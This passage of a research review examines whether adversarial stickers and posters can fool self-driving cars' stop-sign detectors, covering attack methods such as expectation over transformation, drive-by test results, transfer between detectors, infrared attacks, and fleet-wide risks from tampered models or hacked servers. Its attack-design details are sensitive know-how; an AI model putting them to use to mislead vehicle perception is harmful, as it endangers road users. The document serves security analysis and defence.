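The tests on A4 paper were at even closer range. A full-size stop sign can be 30 inches wide, more than three and a half times the width of an A4 sheet, so the two test distances are equivalent to roughly 2 and 5 metres from a real sign. Fine patterns would probably be weaker still at 15 metres, roughly the braking distance at 30 miles an hour, but the paper tests could not confirm this.

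Lu and colleagues expected a car to correct any remaining errors by majority vote over recent frames. They thought attacks were weakest from far away, where the car first detects the sign, so correct readings would accumulate first. That depends on the detector finding distant signs reliably. At 1.5 metres, YOLO missed 72 per cent of the unaltered prints, and a vote at that rate would reject an unaltered stop sign. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that tracking objects across frames makes attacks harder, but that carefully designed patterns can still succeed. Cars that use spatial memorization have an easier task, since they can remember a sign after they stop detecting it.

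The more basic limitation is that the team calculated each pattern for a single picture. They also acknowledged that their attack on YOLO wasted effort on outputs unrelated to the stop sign. So the experiments are good evidence that such patterns fail, but not that attacks built to survive changes of distance would fail, such as the stickers that Evtimov and colleagues published soon afterwards.

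### Why a detector is harder to fool

The Illinois group answered the sticker paper in October with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017). They ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the sticker team's pictures and videos. Both detectors found every altered sign in the published photographs, and in the videos they found altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. The group gave no percentages and thought the effect too strong to need a significance test.

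They argued that the sticker team's close cropping had made the task easier by removing most of the effect of distance and slant. A detector has to draw its own box around the sign, and the box is usually a little off, so an adversarial pattern has to work wherever it lands in the box. A detector may also use the surroundings, such as the pole and the street corner. YOLO bases each prediction on at least 64×64 pixels, four times as many as in the 32×32 images that the sticker team's classifiers used.

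The group claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical sign, not that detectors were immune. Within two months, three of its four members had done so themselves. Their paper, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), describes patterns that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, including patterns on physical objects, though the changes had to be large. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) adapted the sticker method and used either a poster or stickers to make a detector ignore a stop sign. Detectors are still harder to fool than classifiers, and the patterns that succeed tend to be large, which matters if the attacker wants nobody to notice.

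### Easier ways to hide a stop sign

An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed has simpler options. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) considers whether anyone who wanted to make self-driving cars crash would choose a calculated pattern. This criticism came from within the field, as co-author Ian Goodfellow had introduced the fast gradient sign method four years earlier.

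Supporters of this view point out that an attacker can put a bag over a stop sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. Knocking it over works every time, in any light and from any distance. None of these methods requires knowledge of machine learning, while a calculated pattern does and may still fail on the model in the car. Wind and careless drivers already knock signs over, and some junctions lack a stop sign they should have, so engineers have to design cars to cope with missing signs even if nobody attacks one.

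This argument is hard to answer for a single act of sabotage. It also holds when the car has a good map, because a map that records the stop sign protects against a bag over the sign as well as stickers on it.

The argument that an attacker could simply cover the sign is weaker when the attacker wants the alteration to last. Gilmer and colleagues concede that a subtle change can be easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone discovers it. If 50 driverless cars pass a junction each day, a bag that fools all of them but comes off after one day would mislead 50 cars, while stickers that fool only one car in ten but stay up for 100 days would mislead 500. A bag also hides the sign from human drivers, so it is a poor tool for someone who wants only driverless cars to fail.

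Simple methods also fall short when an attacker wants a car to detect a sign that isn't there. The attacker could put up a false stop sign or wear a T-shirt with one printed on it, which Gilmer and colleagues note that many shops sell. Both work on detectors, but people can see them too. Only a calculated pattern can make a car detect a stop sign without drawing people's attention. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* describes stickers that people would probably ignore but that cause a detector to report a stop sign where there is none.

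Experience with other AI systems supports Gilmer and colleagues on what attackers usually do. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) cite abundant evidence that real attackers use simple tactics, and say that security staff have therefore given adversarial attacks low priority. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), based on deliberate attempts to break such products, adds that simple methods can trick many vision models. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, based on a survey of 271 practitioners, found that researchers often assume attackers have information that is seldom available in practice.

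Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put the case in terms of cost. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, a fraction p of its inputs are attacks, and every attack fools it. A model trained to resist attacks makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, so its accuracy is lower by z. If all errors cost the same, the resistant model is worth having only when

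z < A·p.

If a model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of its inputs are attacked, a defence is worth using only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. But if only one road sign in a million carries a calculated pattern, the defence can cause at most about one extra misreading per million signs. This treats an attack and an ordinary misreading as equally harmful, which is a fair starting point for stop signs, since the car runs the sign either way. But an attacker can choose the junction where that does the most damage, and the acceptable loss of accuracy rises roughly in proportion to the extra harm. Raff and colleagues still expect adversarial attacks to become the easiest option eventually if companies close off all the others.

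### What else tells the car to stop

A driverless taxi with a map of the stop signs can use the map as well as its cameras. Waymo (2020) explains that its cars compare what they sense with the map as they drive. If the cameras miss a sign that the map shows, the car can still stop, and an unnecessary stop usually does little harm.

The comparison also carries a risk. When a Waymo car detects a change in the road, it uploads the change automatically, and the company shares it with the rest of the fleet, sometimes after its mapping team has checked it. If the system mistook an altered stop sign for a removed one, it might delete the sign from the map, which would remove the protection at the junction under attack. Waymo's description does not cover how much evidence a deletion requires.

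Extra cameras give limited protection against altered signs, because every camera facing the sign captures the same stickers, and if the same model reads all the images, it can make the same mistake in each. The 29 cameras on Waymo's Jaguar I-PACE taxis do help when glare or a lorry blocks one view. Lidar provides more independent evidence about false signs. In an example from Waymo (2021), the cameras detect a stop sign in a shop window, and lidar can help show that it is a reflection. The same check should help with a sign projected onto a wall, but probably not with a false sign printed on a real metal plate.

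Zoox's taxis have a similar design, with cameras, lidar, radar, infrared sensors and a detailed map of the roads, according to The Robot Report. Zoox (2025) says its test cars can make a safe stop in an unknown situation. However, a car may not recognise a misread sign as an unknown situation, because a model can assign very high confidence to a wrong answer, as one classifier did in the sticker experiments.

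The Drive argues that a self-driving car that misses an obscured stop sign will still sense crossing vehicles and brake hard. Waymo's maps also show when crossing traffic has a stop sign, so its cars can react if another car approaches too fast to obey it. Backup collision-avoidance systems can slow or stop the taxi if the main system fails to respond. These safeguards should prevent many crashes, but they work only once the sensors have detected the other vehicle. If a parked van hides a crossing car until the taxi is 10 metres away, the taxi cannot stop in time at 30 miles an hour, though it could if it had slowed for the sign.

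These layers make a crash much less likely than a misreading. The size of the difference is unclear because neither Waymo's account of its maps nor its general description of the car reports any tests with altered signs.

### The record of real incidents

A limited web search found no confirmed crash caused by a calculated change to a road sign. The search did not include the crash reports that companies file with American regulators.

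In the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm and near-harm from AI, the entries on these attacks concern research. One is the IEEE Spectrum article about the 2017 stickers. Another is MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020), about researchers who altered a sign to test the cars' camera system. *Incident 159* covers an attack by Tencent's Keen Security Lab on lane recognition in Tesla's Autopilot. Tesla considered the attack impractical. Raff and colleagues looked for real adversarial attacks on AI systems of all kinds, and none of the eight cases they examined involved a car. They think such attacks are rare because an attacker seldom has full knowledge of the target model.

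The lack of known crashes is weak evidence that altered signs are mostly a laboratory effect. The number of known crashes depends on how many people try the attack, how often it works and how often investigators recognise the cause. If nobody has tried it, there would be no known crashes even if the attack worked every time.

Waymo reports more than 200 million miles of driving. If none of those miles included a crash caused by an altered sign, we could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about one per 67 million miles. That would be reassuring for passengers under present conditions, but it would not show how a car responds to an altered sign, because Waymo's cars may never have passed one.

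Investigators could also miss the cause. After a crash at a stop sign with a few stickers on it, they would find it only if they suspected the stickers and replayed the car's images through its model. In a car with driver assistance, they might conclude that the driver wasn't paying attention. Tests on real cars avoid both problems, because the researchers know which signs they altered and how many times they tried.

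## The view that the shared model and server are the greater danger

An attacker who alters a stop sign can mislead only the cars that pass it. Charlie Miller, one of two researchers who took remote control of a Jeep in 2015, called car hacking in general "a tough way to hurt someone". Suo, Chen and Goggin (2019) quote this remark in *State-of-the-art Security Attacks on Sensor-Rich Automated Vehicles with Wireless Linkage*, but expect it to become less true as companies build self-driving fleets. They argue that a fleet with shared software is an "infrastructure-scale target" that might attract criminals or even governments.

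### Who holds this view

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave the best-known warning when asked about cyber security at a meeting of American state governors in July 2017. In The Singju Post's transcript, *The Future The World & Technology*, Musk calls "a fleet-wide hack" one of the biggest risks for autonomous vehicles. He said that someone who hacked every self-driving Tesla could, as a prank, "send them all to Rhode Island", and that this would be the end of Tesla. Musk had some reason to worry, because a few months earlier, according to Electrek's *The Big Tesla Hack*, a researcher had found a way to send commands to any car in the fleet through one Tesla server.

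Musk wanted passengers to have a button that no software could override, which would give them control of the car and cut its link to the servers. Such a button would achieve less in Tesla's Cybercab, a taxi launched in Austin in September 2026. It has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger might be able to stop it but could not drive it. Kara Kockelman, a transport engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told Taiwan's Central News Agency (2026) that hacking is the biggest risk with such vehicles. She also thinks self-driving cars with good support could be five or even ten times as safe as human drivers.

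*Kill Switch*, a 2019 report by the American campaign group Consumer Watchdog, makes a similar argument about ordinary internet-connected cars. Carmakers save money by reusing software across models, and the report compares the result to a monoculture, a population of near-identical plants that a single disease can wipe out. After Miller and a colleague hacked the Jeep, its maker had to recall 1.4 million vehicles. The report also describes a "Home Base Attack", in which someone breaks into a carmaker's servers and sends malicious software to the whole fleet as an update.

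The report's headline estimate of 3,000 deaths from one attack is much weaker than its general argument. The group assumes that 7 per cent of cars are on the road at the evening peak, that the malware has reached 80 per cent of them, that 80 per cent of those crash, and that one crash in 200 is fatal. This gives about one death for every 4,500 vulnerable cars, or about 670 deaths among the three million cars a large maker sells in a year. The group then raises the rate, without data, to one death for every 1,000 cars because an attacker could also disable airbags and overwhelm the emergency services.

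Its proposed remedy is a 50-cent switch that physically disconnects the car from the internet. This would block commands sent during an attack, but it would not stop malware already in the car and set to act on a certain date, one of the report's own scenarios.

Security researchers had made the monoculture argument about office computers much earlier. Geer (2003), in *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, warns that attacks spread most easily when all machines are identical, because an attack that works on one works on the next. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, compares this to the Irish potato famine, when a rot destroyed a crop of a single variety, but thinks the comparison exaggerates the danger for computers. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, partly because machines with the same operating system had different firewalls,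 settings and antivirus software.

This objection is weaker for a driverless fleet. One company chooses the hardware, software and network for every car, so the cars resemble the potatoes more closely than office computers did.

In *Class Breaks*, Schneier (2016) calls a flaw a class break if it defeats a whole class of systems instead of just one. A burglar has to pick each mechanical lock separately, but someone who finds a design flaw in a hotel's electronic locks may be able to make a card that opens every door.

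### A sign, a model and a server

An altered sign, a tampered model and a lost server affect different numbers of cars at once and need different repairs, though people often speak of "fleet-wide" failure as one kind of event.

An altered sign exploits a flaw that every car in the fleet has, but only where the sign stands. If 50 cars from a fleet of 4,000 pass the junction each day, the sign can affect at most one car in 80 that day. The attacker could publish the sticker pattern for others to print, but someone would still have to visit each junction and put the stickers up. Removing them ends the attack at that junction, even if the flaw remains in the model.

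An attacker who tampers with a model's training data, weights or delivery can get the compromised model into every car through an ordinary update, without going near a road. If the model misbehaves only when it sees a certain roadside object, the cars will fail a few at a time, as with an altered sign. If the attacker has also changed the surrounding software so that it acts at a set time, all the cars can fail together. In either case, the company has to find the tampering and install a clean model.

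A power cut or a programming error could take down a server without any attacker. Each car should still be able to stop safely because the driving model runs on board, so the main danger is a large number of cars stopped in the road. A break-in at the server is more serious, because the intruder could send commands or install a compromised model. Musk's Rhode Island prank would require such a break-in.

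### One failure a day in two fleets

When one shared fault makes many units fail at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. In Lawfare's *Heartbleed as Metaphor*, Geer quotes a definition of "common-mode failure", the term used by the American standards institute NIST. According to the definition, one particularly insidious cause is a design fault that makes redundant copies of the same software fail under identical conditions. Geer calls all failures without such a shared cause "merely local tragedies".

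A shared cause can make every car in a fleet fail at once without raising the average number of failures. For example, two fleets might each have 4,000 cars. In the first, each car has a 1 in 4,000 chance of failing on any day, independently of the others. In the second, there is a 1 in 4,000 chance each day that every car fails, and otherwise none do. Both fleets average one failure a day, since 4,000 × 1/4,000 = 1.

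| | Cars fail independently | All cars fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no failure | 37% | 99.975% |
| Standard deviation of the daily number | 1 | 63 |
| A day with 10 or more failures | Once in about 25,000 years | Once in about 11 years |
| A day with 100 or more failures | Practically never | Once in about 11 years |

In the independent fleet, the chance of exactly k failures in a day is close to e⁻¹/k!, where k! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to k. The chance of 100 failures in one day is therefore about 1 in 10¹⁵⁹. In the other fleet, all 4,000 cars fail on the same day, once every 4,000 days on average, and no cars fail on the days between.

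In the long run, the two fleets have the same number of crashes per mile, but in the short run that figure can be misleading. Suppose each car drives 150 miles a day and every failure causes a crash. Both fleets then average one crash per 600,000 miles. Over three years, each fleet would drive 657 million miles, more than three times the distance Waymo reports. The independent fleet would have about 1,100 crashes, while the other fleet would have a 76 per cent chance of having none. If it had none, it would look far safer.

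To be 95 per cent confident that the whole fleet fails less than once in 4,000 days, a company would need about 12,000 days, or 33 years, without such a failure. Doubling the fleet doubles the miles driven but doesn't shorten the wait, because all the cars share the same daily risk. Schneier says driverless cars may be much safer than cars with human drivers "until suddenly they're not". Yarin and Anand (2026), in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, note that the industry currently measures safety only by crashes, and that Waymo claims over 90 per cent fewer collisions than human drivers. Their own concern is what happens to passengers, but a low crash rate is also weak evidence about rare failures of the whole fleet.

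Harm can grow faster than the number of failures that happen together. If each failure always did the same harm, the two fleets would be equally bad over a century. In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) simulated what happens when hacked cars stop where they are. Two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes block a two-lane road if their centres are within 14 metres of each other, because no car can weave between them. If one car stops at random in each lane of a one-kilometre road, the chance of a blockage is 2.8 per cent. If six stop in each lane, 36 pairs could block the road, and the chance is more than twenty times as high, at just over 60 per cent.

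Vivek and colleagues applied this to a street map of Manhattan and found that the street network breaks into disconnected pieces at about 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane. If hackers disabled all the cars of one of the four largest makers during rush hour, the chance of disruption across the city would be over 40 per cent. Ordinary accidents are far too few to have this effect, since New York City has at most about 30 at once.

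A driverless-taxi fleet of today's size would be too small to do this. In the simulation, more than 95 per cent of Manhattan's street network stayed open when fewer than about 2,500 cars were disabled. A fleet of 4,000 would normally be spread over several cities. Local effects could still be serious. In one run, 2,500 disabled cars blocked over 70 per cent of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park. Disabled cars in the simulation stop in their lanes, and cars that managed to pull over would block fewer roads.

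The figure of eleven years is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real chance of a fleet-wide failure. A fixed daily chance is also the wrong model for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can wait for rush hour. Schneier compares class breaks to floods, which hit everyone in a neighbourhood or no one, but points out that a flood, unlike an attacker, does not adapt to the defences people build.

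### One fix for every car

Sharing software also has advantages. In a reply printed with Geer's 2003 article, Dave Aucsmith pointed out that airlines standardise their fleets, even though one design defect could then ground every aircraft, because variety makes aircraft more expensive to buy, run and maintain. Schneier likewise argues that a single system secured by experts is far safer than two run by people with less expertise. A company with two driving models would have to test and defend both.

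The best argument for sharing a model is that flaws can be fixed quickly. Suppose a flaw affects each car about once in 4,000 days, independently of the others. The owner of one car might wait eleven years to see it, but a company with 4,000 cars would see it about once a day. If engineers needed 30 days to find the cause and update every car, the flaw would cause about 30 failures in total, instead of about 365 every year. When a human driver learns from a near miss, other drivers don't get the benefit of that lesson.

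Tesla has fixed some fleet-wide problems quickly. In May 2018, Consumer Reports declined to recommend Tesla's Model 3, partly because of inconsistent braking. About a week later, according to Consumer Watchdog, Tesla updated all Model 3s over the air, and the same test car's stopping distance fell by nearly 20 feet. Tesla also fixed the main flaw in its fleet server within hours of the researcher's report in 2017. Geer, despite his warnings about monoculture, argues that devices society relies on must allow updates in the field, because their makers will never remove every error in advance.

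But this protection works only if a fault appears in a few cars first or a friendly researcher finds it. If all the cars fail at once, a quick fix shortens the disruption but cannot prevent it. Updates can also introduce faults. In February 2018, a Chrysler update left some owners without heating, navigation or a rear-view camera. Consumer Watchdog asks whether someone could disable a car's brakes through the same channel that Tesla used to improve them.

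A company could limit the damage by dividing its fleet. If the 4,000 cars formed two groups that failed independently, 2,000 would fail together about every five and a half years. With 20 groups, 200 cars would fail together about every 200 days. The average would still be one car failure a day, but the worst likely day would be much less severe. This fits Schneier's remark that two systems are little better than one. Vivek and colleagues similarly estimate that if a city's connected cars used 20 separate networks, a break-in at one would have less than a 10 per cent chance of fragmenting the city.

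Separate networks would limit a break-in, but they would not help with a flaw in a driving model that all the cars share. The groups would need different models for that, and those might still fail together. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) tested systems that make decisions about people and found that those with shared training data more consistently failed the same individuals. Results for systems built on a shared model were mixed. If shared training data has the same effect in driving, 20 models trained on one company's road data would give less protection than the calculation for independent groups suggests.

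## Does an altered sign still work as the car approaches?

A stop sign looks five times as wide from 5 metres as from 25, so a car driving towards it photographs the same stickers at many different sizes. Lu and colleagues argued in 2017 that this change of scale stops altered signs from working, but they had calculated each pattern for a single picture. Other researchers soon calculated patterns to work throughout a car's approach, and within two years they had fooled detectors with video filmed from moving cars.

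### Calculating for every distance at once

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation. It looks for the altered image x' that makes a model most confident of a wrong answer y on average, over random changes like those a camera causes:

maximise the average over t of [ log P( y | t(x') ) − λ·d( t(x'), t(x) ) ]

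Each t is a random combination of changes in size, rotation, position, brightness and noise, so t(x') is one picture that a camera might take. P is the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer. The distance d measures how different the altered and original pictures would look to a person, and λ sets the penalty for that difference. At each step, the program draws new transformations, computes the gradient through them and adjusts x'.

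Suppose an attacker can choose between three patterns, and the model gives the wrong answer these probabilities at three distances:

| Pattern | 5 m | 15 m | 25 m | Average | Average logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine dots | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.46 | −1.17 |
| Broad blocks | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.36 |
| Dots and blocks | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.71 | −0.57 |

An attacker working from one photograph taken at 5 metres would choose the fine dots, which do little at the distances where a car has to start braking. The broad blocks are much better overall across the three distances. Dots and blocks together have a slightly higher plain average than blocks alone, but the logarithm heavily penalises the combination's near-failure at 25 metres, so the method selects the blocks. This suits the attacker, because a car may need only a short run of correct readings to register the sign.

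Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs in this way and tested each under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the classifier gave the wrong answer they had chosen 96.4 per cent of the time. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an adversarial surface pattern and photographed it from 100 viewpoints. The classifier called it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong answer in 16 and recognised a turtle in two.

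The method guarantees nothing outside the range of views the attacker simulates. For the flat images, the team varied the size only between 0.9 and 1.4 times the original, which is roughly how much a sign appears to grow as a car moves from 14 metres to 9 metres away. They found that a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the image, which is probably one reason the patterns that work on roads are so easy to see.

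### Why a detector is harder to fool

A classifier gives one answer for one cropped picture, but a detector makes many overlapping predictions about the same part of a scene. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, the 2018 paper by Eykholt and colleagues, describes this process in YOLO v2. The detector divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell, for a total of 1,805. For each box, it estimates the probability that the box contains an object and the probability of each of 80 object types. It multiplies the probability that the box contains an object by the highest object-type probability, discards boxes that score below a threshold, and then removes overlapping duplicates.

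To hide a stop sign, an attacker has to push the stop-sign score below the threshold in every box that covers it. Suppose there are 20 such boxes and a pattern suppresses each one in 95 per cent of frames. If the boxes failed independently, the sign would vanish in only 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, of frames. In practice the boxes share most of their pixels and tend to fail together, which helps the attacker. Still, *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) reports a widespread belief that a detector's thousands of starting boxes act as an ensemble and make it naturally robust.

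The sign also moves across the grid as the car approaches, so different cells become responsible for detecting it. Eykholt and colleagues found that their first patterns failed as soon as the sign moved from its original place in the picture. They therefore placed and rotated the sign at random while calculating the pattern, and at each step they adjusted the pattern to lower the highest stop-sign probability in any box. They also penalised differences between neighbouring pixels. Without this penalty, the patterns were speckled and lost their effect with distance, much as Lu and colleagues had predicted for fine detail.

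An appearing attack, which makes a detector report a sign that isn't there, is easier than hiding a real sign because it needs only one box with a high enough score. Success rates for appearing attacks are therefore weak evidence of how easily someone could hide a real sign.

### The first attacks on detectors

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, attacked the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN. The step that prunes its region proposals has no usable gradient, so they ran the first stage normally, held its proposals fixed, and attacked the classification of all of them together. They recoloured only the red part of the stop sign and left the white lettering intact so that people could still read it.

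The researchers printed three strongly altered stop signs. One was meant to be detected as a person, one as a sports ball, and one as anything except a stop sign. Indoors, they photographed each from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres). The detector did not report a stop sign as its top answer in 93 per cent of positions for the first two signs and 73 per cent for the third. For fainter versions of the same patterns, the figure was 13 to 53 per cent. None of the strong patterns worked at 60 degrees to the side, an angle the team had not simulated.

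In the drive-by test, each altered sign stood beside an ordinary one in a car park, and a car drove towards the pair from about 200 feet (61 metres) away at 5 to 15 miles an hour. The detector found the ordinary sign in every frame but recognised the altered signs as stop signs in only one of 1,217 frames. The ordinary sign rules out poor visibility as the cause of the missed detections, so this is strong evidence against the claim that distance alone defeats such attacks.

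The same patterns transferred badly to other detectors. The team showed the indoor photographs to seven of them, and six found a stop sign in all 15 pictures of the third pattern. The "person" pattern did better, fooling three of the seven in most pictures. But another version of Faster R-CNN, built on a different image-processing network, found the stop sign in all 15, so sharing a general design with the surrogate was evidently not enough for a pattern to transfer.

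Eykholt and colleagues used YOLO v2 to calculate their patterns, then filmed the altered signs from distances of 30 feet (9 metres) or less. They also ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN. The table shows the share of frames in which each detector failed to find the stop sign.

| Alteration and place | YOLO v2 (known to the attacker) | Faster R-CNN (transfer) |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 85.6% | 85.9% |
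| Poster, outdoors | 72.5% | 40.2% |
| Two stickers, indoors | 85.0% | 58.9% |
| Two stickers, outdoors | 63.5% | 18.9% |

Outdoors, the stickers lost more than two thirds of their effect against a different detector. The team also saw the patterns fail in poor light, at long range and at sharp angles, when the camera could make out only the sign's shape, colour and lettering. The videos begin only 9 metres from the sign, by which point a car at 30 miles an hour should already be braking.

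### Reaching 25 metres from a moving car

In *Seeing isn't Believing*, which appeared at a security conference in 2019, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tested hiding and appearing attacks at greater distances and wider angles, from 5 to 25 metres and up to 60 degrees to the side, on a sunny day and a cloudy one. Their stickers covered a fifth to a quarter of the stop sign.

Two changes to the calculation improved the hiding attack. In the first, a program collected street scenes from an image search and placed the altered sign where a real one would stand. With the camera facing the sign, this raised the average success against YOLO v3 from 31 to 53 per cent of frames. The second change disturbed the values inside the network as well as its final scores, and raised the figure to 60 per cent.

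Realistic scenes mattered because detectors use a sign's surroundings, as Lu and colleagues had suggested. In one outdoor comparison, the stickers hid the sign from YOLO v3 in 77 per cent of frames when it had no pole, but in 53 per cent when it stood on its pole. Tests of a loose sign, or of one in an office corridor, therefore tend to overstate the attack's success.

The hiding attack worked better from far away than from nearby. It hid the sign in an average of 89 per cent of frames between 20 and 25 metres, and 70 per cent between 10 and 15. The team attributes this to the detector getting better at finding signs as they come closer, so some of the long-range success probably had nothing to do with the stickers. Even at 89 per cent, a car travelling at 30 miles an hour would detect the sign in about one of the 11 frames it records between 25 and 20 metres. The car's tracker determines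 whether one detection is enough to make it stop.

For the appearing attack, the team nested one pattern inside another. From far away, the whole poster covers only a few pixels, and the detector responds to all of it. Up close, the centre alone covers the same number of pixels, so the detector can respond to a second pattern there instead. On the cloudy day, with the poster straight ahead, it produced a false stop sign in more than 80 per cent of frames at every distance up to 25 metres. On the sunny day, its effect weakened quickly beyond 15 metres, which the team blamed on reflections.

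They then fixed a phone inside a car and drove past the signs at 6 and 30 kilometres an hour, on a straight road and while turning at a crossroads. The hiding attack worked in 60 to 75 per cent of frames and the appearing attack in 63 to 81 per cent. The higher speed made little difference. These are the most realistic of the early results, but a drive from 25 metres at 30 kilometres an hour lasts only three seconds. It gives about 90 frames of the same sign in the same light, which is much weaker evidence than 90 separate trials.

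The model used to calculate a pattern strongly affected how well it worked on other detectors. Patterns calculated on Faster R-CNN hid the sign from four other detectors in 58 to 78 per cent of outdoor frames. Patterns calculated on YOLO v3 usually hid it in less than 20 per cent. An attacker without access to the target detector would not know beforehand which model to use.

### Patterns from 2025 and 2026

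Recent appearing attacks work from further away and transfer better between detectors. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjust the inputs of an image generator, instead of individual pixels, until a detector mistakes the generated picture for a stop sign. The picture might be a sign-like board with a ghost on it. The team printed the results 60 centimetres wide and filmed them from up to 30 metres away. The false stop sign worked in 85 per cent of frames in sunshine, 75 per cent under cloud and 48 per cent at night. A false 5-kilometre-an-hour speed limit worked in at least 96 per cent of frames in all three conditions.

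The team calculated the stop-sign pattern using YOLO v5, and in sunshine it fooled Faster R-CNN in every frame at every distance. Against YOLO v4, it worked in every frame within 10 metres but in only 17 per cent of frames between 25 and 30 metres. The team also retested the 2019 poster by Zhao and colleagues. It worked up to about 15 metres on YOLO v3, the model it was made for, which fits the earlier result for a sunny day. In a simulation with seven other detectors, it succeeded between 0.5 and 20 per cent of the time.

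In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) improve transfer to other detectors by calculating one pattern on two detectors together. They tested the patch on image files with SSD, a detector not used in the calculation. Its accuracy score was 57 with a plain grey patch and 32 with theirs. They also printed patches and filmed them in real scenes, but gave no success rates for different distances or weather.

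There is less new evidence on hiding or changing a real sign, and much of it comes from short range. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a test vehicle approached a printed ShapeShifter sign from 50 metres away. The sign fooled the car's object detector at 25 and 20 metres, but a second model, which traces the outlines of objects, still found it. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers stuck two paper bars on a real 35-mile-an-hour sign and photographed it from four distances of up to 4.6 metres. Four ordinary classifiers were tested at each distance, and 10 of their 16 answers were wrong. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports that patches along the edge of a sign worked about equally well from different angles but less well from farther away. The researchers printed the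 signs on A4 paper, so the drop with distance may partly reflect the signs' small size.

Attackers can also use infrared light, which many cameras detect but people cannot see. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), a car approached an illuminated sign from 30 metres. Success rates ranged from 80 to 99 per cent at 10 kilometres an hour and from 84 to 98 per cent at 30 kilometres an hour. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes an infrared display mounted in front of a sign. In one set of tests, it worked poorly at 5 metres and better between 10 and 20 metres, so the attack does not always become more effective as the car approaches.

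### When a good average is not enough

Expectation over transformation improves an attack's average success across views, but the attack can still fail along a stretch of road. Yuan and Zhang (2026) measured this in *AdvScene* by building three-dimensional computer models of real scenes from photographs, attaching a fixed patch to an object in each scene, and rendering it from many distances and angles. Patches that succeeded from the view they were made for often failed outside a narrow range around it. Simulating the scene's geometry while computing the patch widened that range.

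Their results also cast doubt on the common shortcut of pasting a resized and tilted pattern onto photographs instead of filming a printed one. Yuan and Zhang compared their models and the pasting method with physical tests in seven scenes. The success rates from their models agreed with the real ones to 99.3 per cent, and those from pasting to 93.5 per cent. Pasting was most misleading close up and from the side, where it could give high success rates for patches that almost never worked in reality.

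Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *MotionPatch*, found a similar weakness in patterns that hide pedestrians. They rebuilt driving scenes with walking figures and tested older clothing patterns on them. A well-known patch from 2019 succeeded only 23 per cent of the time on average, even though the attacker knew the detector. The team's method penalises a pattern for working much better in one frame than in the next, to make its success steadier over consecutive frames.

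How long an adversarial pattern stays in view can determine whether the car reacts. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues put a false stop sign, disguised as a red flower, on pedestrians' T-shirts in a driving simulator. One pedestrian never made the car stop in ten runs. Two standing pedestrians, each wearing half of a larger pattern, also failed to stop it. When the two walked alongside the car and kept the pattern in view, the car stopped in up to half the runs.

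### Speeds, distances and weather still to test

An attacker who knows the model can make a sign that misleads it during most of an approach. Chen and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both showed this from moving cars, with different detectors, so it is wrong to say that distance and angle defeat altered signs in general. Lu and colleagues are still right that a pattern calculated for one view soon fails in others. Success is much less predictable when the attacker doesn't know the model, especially for hiding attacks.

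Most of these tests took place at low speed, and the fastest drives were at 30 kilometres an hour (about 19 mph). Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that needs 15 metres to stop from 30 mph needs about 34 metres from 45 mph and 60 metres from 60 mph. Most of the tests began no more than 30 metres from the sign. Chen and colleagues started at 61 metres, but drove at 15 mph or less. On a fast road, a detector has fewer frames in which to find a hidden sign, which helps the attacker, but the pattern also has to work from further away, where it covers fewer pixels.

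Researchers have tested altered signs fairly often in sunshine and cloud but only occasionally at night. The drop from 85 to 48 per cent in the night test by Ma and colleagues suggests that daytime results are a poor guide to other conditions. Rain, fog, snow and the glare of headlights on a wet sign have been tested little. These conditions could obscure the pattern, but they also make an unaltered sign harder to detect, so a useful test would need an ordinary sign beside the altered one, as in the car park test by Chen and colleagues.

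## Would people notice an altered sign?

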